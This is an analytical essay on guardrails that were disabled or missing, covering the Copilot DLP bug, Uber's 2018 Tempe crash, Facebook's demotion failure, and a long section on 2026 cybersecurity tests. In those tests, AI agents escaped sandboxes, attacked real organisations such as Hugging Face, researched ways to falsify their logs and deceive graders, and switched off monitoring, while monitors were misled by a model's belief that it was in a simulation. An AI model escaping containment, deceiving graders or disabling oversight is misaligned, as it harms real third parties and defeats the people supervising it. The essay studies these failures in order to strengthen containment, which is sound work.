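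In early 2026, Microsoft found an unintended gap in the safeguards of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's emails. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot away from them. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that a code error let Copilot summarise labelled emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. The inbox was unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, and Microsoft has deployed a fix. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also attributes the exposure to rules that did not apply in those two folders.

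The policy was on, the labels were correct, and a test with a labelled email in the inbox would have passed. To find the fault, an administrator would have needed to put a labelled email in every folder and ask for a summary of each one. Microsoft told WFMD that the user had written the emails, which limits the harm. However, TechRadar notes that a sent message may include the incoming messages it replies to.

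WFMD reports that the fault began on 21 January, while TechRadar reports that it was discovered that day. If TechRadar is right, the policy may have been failing before then, and an investigator who counted summaries only from 21 January would miss any earlier ones.

### Four reasons for a gap

An operator may leave a surface uncovered for four main reasons. It may plan to cover the surface later (planned staging), or it may apply a restriction only where the law requires one (legal tailoring). The guardrail may be unable to handle the content, or may handle it too badly to be worth running (a technical limit). The gap may also be an oversight, such as a coding error or a forgotten surface.

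| Reason | Example | What an outside test would find |
|---|---|---|
| Planned staging | Grok's limits on revealing images, if xAI always meant to extend them from X to the website | The gap closes on later dates |
| Legal tailoring | X's block on such images only where they are illegal | The outcome changes at a border |
| Technical limit | Meta's Hebrew classifier and Instagram comments | The gap follows a language or content type |
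| Oversight | Copilot and the Sent Items folder | No reliable pattern |

Legal tailoring is probably the easiest cause to recognise from outside. An auditor can keep the account, prompt and surface the same, change only the country, and compare the results with each country's laws. A difference between countries can also have a technical cause, as with Model Armor's regional skip. Tailoring is an unlikely explanation if the countries have the same law.

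A technical limit is harder to confirm. The auditor can check whether every file gets through or only some, but a file route that someone forgot to screen would give the same result as one the guardrail cannot read. The product's documentation may settle the question, as it partly does for AISIX. API7 clearly knows that the file routes are unscreened, so if the gap surprised an operator, the oversight would be the operator's rather than API7's.

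Tests run on a single day can't show whether a safeguard is missing because of a staged rollout or by mistake. Repeated tests show when a gap closes, but the company may have closed it as planned, after finding a bug, or under public pressure. X tightened Grok's restrictions after an international outcry, so their sequence doesn't reveal what the company had intended in December. A release plan or engineering ticket from before the outcry would be much better evidence. Outsiders can't test a company's internal test systems, so they learn of a gap there only if it causes an incident or the company discloses it.

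Virginia's claim against SpaceX doesn't fit any of the four reasons, because the state alleges that the defendants weakened Grok's safeguards on purpose to win users. Reuters' 98 attempts with Grok can't confirm or refute that allegation, since a forgotten guardrail and a deliberately omitted one would let through the same pictures.

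## Two earlier cases of protections that were off: Uber in 2018 and Facebook in 2021 and 2022

An investigator can often tell from a company's own data, but not from test prompts, whether somebody forgot a protection or switched it off on purpose. The fullest public example comes from self-driving cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

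### What was off, and why

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes to slow or stop the car if the driver doesn't react. It can detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. In Uber's test cars, both the warning and the braking worked when a person was driving and turned off automatically whenever Uber's software took over. Uber had deliberately designed the cars this way, with Volvo's help.

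Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands. These are reasonable engineering concerns, since a car with two computers sending competing commands to its brakes could be dangerous.

The conflict turned out to be fixable. Uber stopped road testing after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system takes priority in which circumstances, so City Safety could stay on. Interference therefore explains why Uber couldn't run both systems in March 2018, but not why it tested at up to 45 mph on public roads before solving the problem. (No federal standard required City Safety, so turning it off broke none.)

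Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary report, wrote instead that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to reduce "erratic behavior". The final report links a similar concern to Uber's own braking software, so the magazine may have conflated two decisions. The distinction matters for comparisons with AI guardrails because Uber restrained its own braking to avoid false alarms, much as an operator might relax a filter to avoid false blocks, but turned off Volvo's because the two systems clashed.

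### How Uber's software held back

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when this second began. If the danger remained after the second ended, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

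The car's recordings show how this worked out in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, not in the car's path |
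| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the one-second suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; the alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never identified the object as steadily crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. For the first 4.4 seconds, the system was running but assessed the situation incorrectly. It detected the danger only in the last 1.2 seconds, and then withheld braking.

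A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from the point of impact when suppression began. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. On these figures, if the car had braked fully at that moment, it would have stopped just short of Herzberg or, allowing for the time brakes take to build up, hit her at low speed. By the same calculation, if the software had braked at once but within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because braking would have built up slowly, at 5 m/s³. The limits therefore seem to have mattered more than the one-second pause. Uber later removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard to soften a collision.

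### What Volvo's system would have done

The Volvo module that normally records City Safety's activity had no data from the trip because the system was off. Investigators had to rely on simulations and tests to find out what City Safety would have done.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with different walking speeds and crossing angles, based on video from the car. It assumed that the driver did nothing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed Herzberg, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

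Volvo had an obvious interest in these results, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possibilities, and nobody knows how likely each one was, so 17 out of 20 doesn't mean an 85% chance of survival. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the top speed at which City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the brakes would have come on.

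A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, helps with that last doubt. Thatcham drove the same model at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In an earlier test by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that a standard Volvo "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which seems about right, perhaps a little cautious.

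### The operator as compensating measure

Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's own was limited, so Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

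An attentive operator could well have prevented this crash. The NTSB estimated that one would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the terms used for shutdown valves, she was unavailable for that time, although many of the glances were short enough that she might still have reacted to a hazard.

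The operator had completed the route 73 times under computer control, and people are consistently poor at watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber had also weakened this protection in the autumn of 2017 by going from two operators per car to one, after giving operators a tablet that made it easier to log events. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash.

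Uber's software gave the operator 0.2 seconds' warning, whereas Volvo's would have given her 2.5. Turning off City Safety therefore removed both a backup for the operator and a warning that might have made her look up. The distracted operator was the only substitute for Volvo's brakes, the hard braking that Uber's software withheld, and the colleague who used to sit beside her. Bridges and Massello wrote their advice never to bypass two protections against the same accident at once for chemical plants, but it applies fully here.

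### In the findings, but not in the probable cause

The NTSB lists 19 findings. The seventh is that Uber switched off Volvo's warning and braking functions without an equally capable replacement, which removed "a layer of safety redundancy" and made testing on public roads riskier. In the fifth, the NTSB criticises Uber for not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and in the eighth it credits Uber with turning Volvo's systems back on.

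The official probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It doesn't mention the disabled braking. The NTSB lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. None of the six recommendations concerns the Volvo system, perhaps because Uber had already turned it back on.

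The wording of the findings differs in the same way. The NTSB states that Uber's failure to guard against complacency "contributed to the crash", but it states only that the disabled braking raised the risks of testing in general. Citing the report as finding that the disabled braking caused Herzberg's death therefore overstates it. But somebody who reads only the probable cause will file the case under distracted driving, and a database compiled from probable-cause statements would not record that a barrier was disabled. Some investigation methods avoid this by recording the state of every barrier separately from the cause.

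The NTSB's choice can reasonably be defended, because a list of causes would never end if it included every missing protection that would have prevented the accident. But the agency did include Arizona's weak oversight, which was much less directly connected to the crash than brakes that would probably have prevented it. Visual Expert, a human factors site, makes the related complaint that the NTSB left the faults of Uber's driving system out of the contributing factors.

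Two board members gave the braking more prominence elsewhere. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his draft testimony to a Senate committee, the agency's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), used it as his example of Uber's inadequate safety culture, which connects it indirectly to the contributing factors. The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a statement attached to the report that, in hindsight, Volvo's system was better able to detect a pedestrian that night.

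### Facebook's missing demotions

In Tempe, one protection was off and another detected the danger too late. At Facebook, systems kept identifying harmful posts, but for months the intended action often didn't follow.

Facebook leaves up some posts it considers harmful but "demotes" them, which Meta, its parent company, describes as reducing their distribution in the feed. For instance, Free Malaysia Today's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) explains that fewer people see a post if an outside fact-checker rates it false. Facebook also demotes posts that its AI systems flag as possibly breaking the rules but that still need human review.

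The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, describes how Facebook's demotion of harmful posts failed. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from repeat offenders, which fact-checkers had already reviewed, were reaching more people instead of fewer. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. During that period, Facebook also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

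October to 11 March is a little over five months at most, and the effect was intermittent, though news reports generally give the duration as six months.

Reports also differ on what the figure for extra views covers. An earlier version of The Verge's story, *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022), applied a rise of "as much as 30 percent" to dubious posts that fact-checkers had reviewed. After hearing from Facebook, The Verge specified that the figure was for accounts designated as repeat misinformation offenders. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) says more broadly that the bug boosted normally demoted posts by up to 30%. A rise in views doesn't prove that Facebook actively promoted anything, because a post that escapes demotion will get more views anyway.

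### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had found "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He attributed the inconsistencies to a software bug. In a later statement to Protocol, Meta said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem. It argued that the bug affected very few views because most posts aren't eligible for demotion, and that other protections, such as fact-checking labels and the removal of posts that break the rules, had stayed in place.

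The leaked report sounds much more serious. It describes a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks", and the company gave the fault its second-highest level of urgency. But the two accounts may be compatible, because the engineers seem to have counted the views on which a demotion could have failed, whereas Meta counted those on which one did. To use an invented figure, if repeat offenders normally get one view in 1,000, a 30% rise adds 0.3 views per 1,000. That is a tiny share of the feed, but on a service of Facebook's size it could still mean an enormous number of people reading false posts.

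Nobody outside Meta can check which description is fairer. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, noted that Osborne supplied no data. Protocol added that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, to new users. Meta's quarterly reports wouldn't settle the question either, since a rise in violent content could come from the bug or from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

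### Detection without enforcement

Like the garden-supplies retailer's log-only guardrail, Facebook's barrier detected bad posts and decided what to do about them but did not act. The retailer's engineer had chosen that setting, but nobody at Facebook had chosen for this to happen. A test of Facebook's classifiers or fact-checkers would have shown that they were working properly. The fault showed up in a measurement of how many people were seeing posts that the company had already marked as bad. A chatbot operator could similarly count the messages that are labelled "block" but still get an answer. That count should be zero, so even one such message is worth investigating.

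The case also departs from the λτ/2 formula for silent failures, which assumes that the operator repairs a fault as soon as a test finds it. Facebook's engineers noticed the surge in October but took until March to repair the fault, so more frequent tests would have helped little. A known fault is more like a bypass, because protection then depends on what the operator puts in place until the repair. Meta pointed to its labels and removals, but those were there before the bug. None of the published accounts mentions a temporary replacement for the missing demotions.

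### How far each case can be trusted

Of the two cases, the Tempe investigation provides much stronger evidence. The NTSB had recordings timed to a fraction of a second, video from inside and outside the car, phone records, and interviews, and it could check them against one another. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't, and records from the streaming service showed what was playing.

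The NTSB's investigation wasn't wholly independent, though. Uber supplied most of the data on its own software, and Volvo and Uber each ran simulations that made their current products look good. Uber's simulation showed that its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. An employee of each company also belonged to the group that examined the car's automation. The NTSB needed their expertise, and it checked the speed and movement data from Uber's system against Volvo's own recorders, which agreed. But it couldn't do a similar check on Uber's explanation of why it had designed its braking that way.

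The public evidence on Facebook is one news outlet's description of an internal report and a few statements from the company defending itself. Meta's admission that demotion failed repeatedly is credible, because the company had every reason to deny it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The engineers weren't writing for the public, which makes their alarm more credible, but they may also have stressed the worst case to get the problem fixed.

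The effect of the missing protection is also easier to estimate in the Uber case. In Tempe, the barrier was needed once, at a known moment, so investigators could work out fairly well what it would have done. Facebook's fault affected an unknown number of posts, and nobody has published view counts from before and after the repair for even one of them. The Facebook case is good evidence that a large company can correctly identify harmful material and still fail to act on it for months, but it can't support an estimate of the harm.

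## The 2026 incidents in tests run without production safeguards

Uber knew that Volvo's automatic braking was off and relied on the operator instead. When AI developers test how well a model can attack computer systems, they similarly switch off the guardrails that apply to customers' requests and rely on an isolated test environment to prevent harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models in such tests had acted against real people or organisations.

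### What the testers disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says it first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

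The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in six of those runs, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. All three happened in a test environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

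On 9 September Anthropic raised the count to four incidents in seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The extra incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although the first count showed that a search can't find incidents in transcripts it doesn't cover.

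Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as part of a simulation, which matters for monitoring.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm from them. On 4 August, the day AISI published the report, OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test at Irregular.

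| Tester | When | Models | Scale | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | About 700 agents in the attack | No direct access; agents found an indirect route |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | January onwards | Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | 7 runs | Open by mistake |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 122 runs | Open on purpose |
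| Irregular, for OpenAI | Reported to OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI models | One affected site described | Open by mistake |

AISI's share of runs (8%) shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's original share (0.004%), because AISI gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which access was merely possible.

### Why the testers switched safeguards off

All three organisations say they left out production safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. If a classifier stops a model at the first question, the model scores zero, even if it could have done serious damage. Developers use these scores to decide how strong a released product's safeguards need to be, so a false zero could lead them to make those safeguards too weak.

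When Anthropic later ran three of its production cyber classifiers on the incident transcripts, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (very roughly 5,000 words), while processing the instructions. The test would not have taken place with those classifiers on.

The missing safeguards differed between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, so an investigator who writes only "production safeguards disabled" would leave out which ones were absent. Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse, but the models kept their safety training. OpenAI left out its classifiers, its production system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI also described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals", so the models themselves may have been less likely to refuse.

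In each case the tester had chosen to bypass the safeguards for a stated purpose, and the bypass needed a compensating measure. Anthropic writes that testing without the safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### Containment as the compensating measure

Containment means keeping a model's actions inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Like a fire wall, and unlike a gas detector, a sandbox can stop an attack without recognising it, but it has to be intact. In Bridges and Massello's formula for average PFD, the bypassed fraction B is 1 for these tests, so the quality of the classifier doesn't affect the result, and protection depends on the sandbox and any other remaining safeguards.

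These tests also need a very reliable sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. A sandbox that failed independently on one run in 10,000 would fail about 14 times over 141,006 runs. Failures caused by a wrong network setting aren't independent, because the setting exposes every run that uses it.

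That is roughly what happened at Irregular. Neither company knew that the environment was connected to the internet until Anthropic's review in July. The January run used the same open route as one of the later incidents, so the fault may well have lasted for months. Nobody ran a check that would have found it. A misconfigured environment at Irregular also exposed OpenAI's models. One supplier's mistakes therefore removed the compensating measure for two developers, much as one broken classifier service can remove several checks.

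Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It said it should have added explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure to verify that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene while a test was running.

Some of the missing safeguards would have been easy to add, such as limits in the prompt. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran part of the Opus 4.7 transcript unchanged, the model kept interacting with the real company's systems in about 69% of reruns. When Anthropic added a note that access was prohibited, it did so in none. For Mythos 5, Anthropic instead added signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A clear prohibition therefore seems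 well worth adding, but I would not want it to be the only safeguard.

OpenAI's containment was stronger in theory. Its sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and other tools monitored the network. But the sandboxes all shared a service for downloading software, which gave agents an indirect way out. OpenAI concluded that it needed overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised against stopping it because they saw no need. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day. Like Facebook's engineers, OpenAI's staff had detected a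 problem without ending it, and the company acknowledges that early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

AISI deliberately left the internet open to the agents while the developers' classifiers were off. It wanted the agents to download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It isolated them from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of that sandbox, but it did not monitor the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and staff then stopped everything within about an hour. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

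Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards as one of five possible contributing factors. The NTSB's list of contributing factors in the Uber crash did not include the Volvo's disabled automatic emergency braking.

### Would Anthropic's safeguards have blocked it?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but it did not describe any test of this. In September, it published a test in which it ran several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The test did not include the January incident.

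| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 55% of actions denied | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

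The classifiers did very well, even though the percentages in the table count only the models' actions and not the instructions, which were enough to trigger the classifiers by themselves. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. For these three transcripts, it's hard to see how an attack could have continued with the classifiers on.

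Auto mode is a check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that can deny an action before it happens. The agent keeps running after a denial and can try something else, so the percentage matters much more than it does for a classifier, where one flag would have ended the session. At 7%, auto mode would have denied over 80 of the more than 1,200 actions in the research model's transcript, and that might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic suggests that the rate may be low because its instructions tell auto mode not to block the intended parts of a hacking exercise.

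The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, so it could have raised an alarm but not blocked anything. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. In this case, the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor then treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the share flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

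Anthropic's July claim therefore holds for the cyber classifiers, holds for auto mode in two of three cases, and fails for the offline monitor in one. The word "deployed" is also ambiguous. Anthropic tested the classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but the earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Fable 5 came out in June. The test shows what newer classifiers would have done, and customers in April may not have had the same protection.

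The problem is worse in the fourth incident, because Opus 4.6 has no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity even when customers use it. Approved organisations can also use Mythos 5 without cyber classifiers. In both cases, "with production safeguards" could describe a system with nothing to block the attack, unless the phrase refers to the safeguards of a different product.

### OpenAI's four claims

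OpenAI makes separate claims about four safeguards, with less detail than Anthropic gives.

OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. It bases this on evaluations of the classifiers but gives no rate or sample size, and does not say that it used the transcripts from the incident. The claim is plausible, because ExploitGym asks models to exploit software flaws and the classifiers exist to block such work. But it is little evidence that the classifiers would have prevented the incident, because OpenAI would have had to turn them off to run the test.

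The production system prompt is more interesting, since OpenAI could have used it without blocking the test. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In what it calls preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the production prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model. (Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes a drop of more than a hundredfold to the ChatGPT set-up, not the Codex one. It may have tested both.)

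The experiment used new runs rather than a replay, which is a strength because the models could respond to the prompt from the beginning. The weakness is the phrase "can drop", which sounds like it describes the best result rather than the average. The experiment, as OpenAI describes it, also can't show what a rate for individual agents means for a large group. One per cent of 700 agents is seven, which might have been enough to do damage. But the agents in July built on one another's discoveries, so seven agents might never have got that far.

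Auto-review uses a second model to check actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each one. This is the closest OpenAI comes to Anthropic's test, but OpenAI does not give the number of transcripts or the percentage flagged. The flagged actions would not necessarily have been stopped. If auto-review had asked for confirmation during an automated test, someone would have had to be there to answer.

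The fourth claim concerns a monitor that OpenAI expanded after the incident. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitor examines a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions. OpenAI describes no test of this claim, but the timing is possible, since the relevant activity began on 8 July and the breach on 11 July. OpenAI also found that the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders, so this monitor may have had more evidence to detect than Anthropic's did in the Mythos 5 case.

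But an alert only helps if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received one and let the test continue, so the claim depends as much on the new response rules as on the monitor.

### What a replay cannot show

A replay feeds an old transcript to a safeguard and records the verdict. It estimates d, the chance of detecting the harm, in the earlier formula c × e × u × d. It assumes that the safeguard covers the surface, is switched on and responds in time. At least one of these assumptions is false for an incident in which somebody had switched the safeguard off.

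Once the safeguard blocks an action, the rest of the transcript also no longer shows what the model would have done, because it was recorded without the block. To address this, Anthropic did a limited number of reruns in which models continued from the moment of a denial. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5, but says it didn't test enough to know how often the model would get around a block.

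Reruns can also show that a real outcome was luck. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on its own once its reasoning identified the target as real, and in July the company took this as a hopeful sign. When the company reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore very weak evidence about the model's safety training.

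The transcripts may also be inaccurate. Some of OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify their own records because they mistakenly believed the test's scorer would read them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's finding and OpenAI's statement could both be true if the log accurately recorded a misleading command. But a reviewer shown only that command would be judging something the agent didn't do, so anyone who replays these transcripts should first compare them with network or server records.

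The replays also do not measure false alarms, because all the transcripts came from known incidents. A monitor that flagged all three of Anthropic's incidents would be of little use if it also flagged every other hacking exercise, and Anthropic says it leaves the classifiers and auto mode out of such tests because they flag so much. The monitors it built afterwards are more relevant because they look for attempts to leave the sandbox rather than for hacking in general. Anthropic reports that they catch the incident behaviour "reliably", but this is to be expected because it designed them with these incidents in mind.

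### What the independent investigators checked

In the Uber case, Thatcham's physical test gave some support to Volvo's simulations. The nearest equivalent here is the work of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of their analysis as 91 pages and OpenAI's as 37.

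The investigators studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Their work is strong evidence for the scale of the incident and the state of the transcripts, but it does not independently confirm that OpenAI's safeguards would have worked. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

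Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, which gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access would let METR examine how the monitors behave on uneventful runs.

### Changes to coverage

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, has criticised companies more broadly for often not deploying safeguards on their internal systems. Both developers' accounts support his criticism. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads, which included these tests. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its internal security, but says "What this work missed was evaluations". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

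Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the production classifiers, it can stay on during a hacking test because it does not block the intended exercise. Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

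Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now verify the sandbox before every evaluation, monitor each run live, and tell the model what it may and may not do. Anthropic wants them to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing similar rules for the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards outside such tests.

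OpenAI has added chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload that gives a model access to tools. The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nearly the opposite happened on 27 June. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. The arrangement would then fail closed, though the failure it handles would be a person not responding rather than a classifier timing out.

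AISI is building finer network controls into its cybersecurity tests, along with live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It will also require a positive reason for giving agents internet access. Tests of maximum ability will still run without the production classifiers, and the new monitors will help compensate for their absence. But the agents being monitored could interfere with the monitors. OpenAI reported in October that agents had switched off monitoring, so a guardrail can be missing because the system it guards disabled it.

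## What investigation methods and incident reporting forms can record

AISI listed disabled safeguards as a possible cause, but the NTSB did not. Investigators in the oil, gas and chemical industries have less discretion over whether to record this, because several of their methods assign every barrier a state, such as "failed" or "missing", whatever the investigator later concludes about causes. These methods were not designed for AI, and some cannot distinguish an absent guardrail from one that made a mistake.

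### The states that established methods offer

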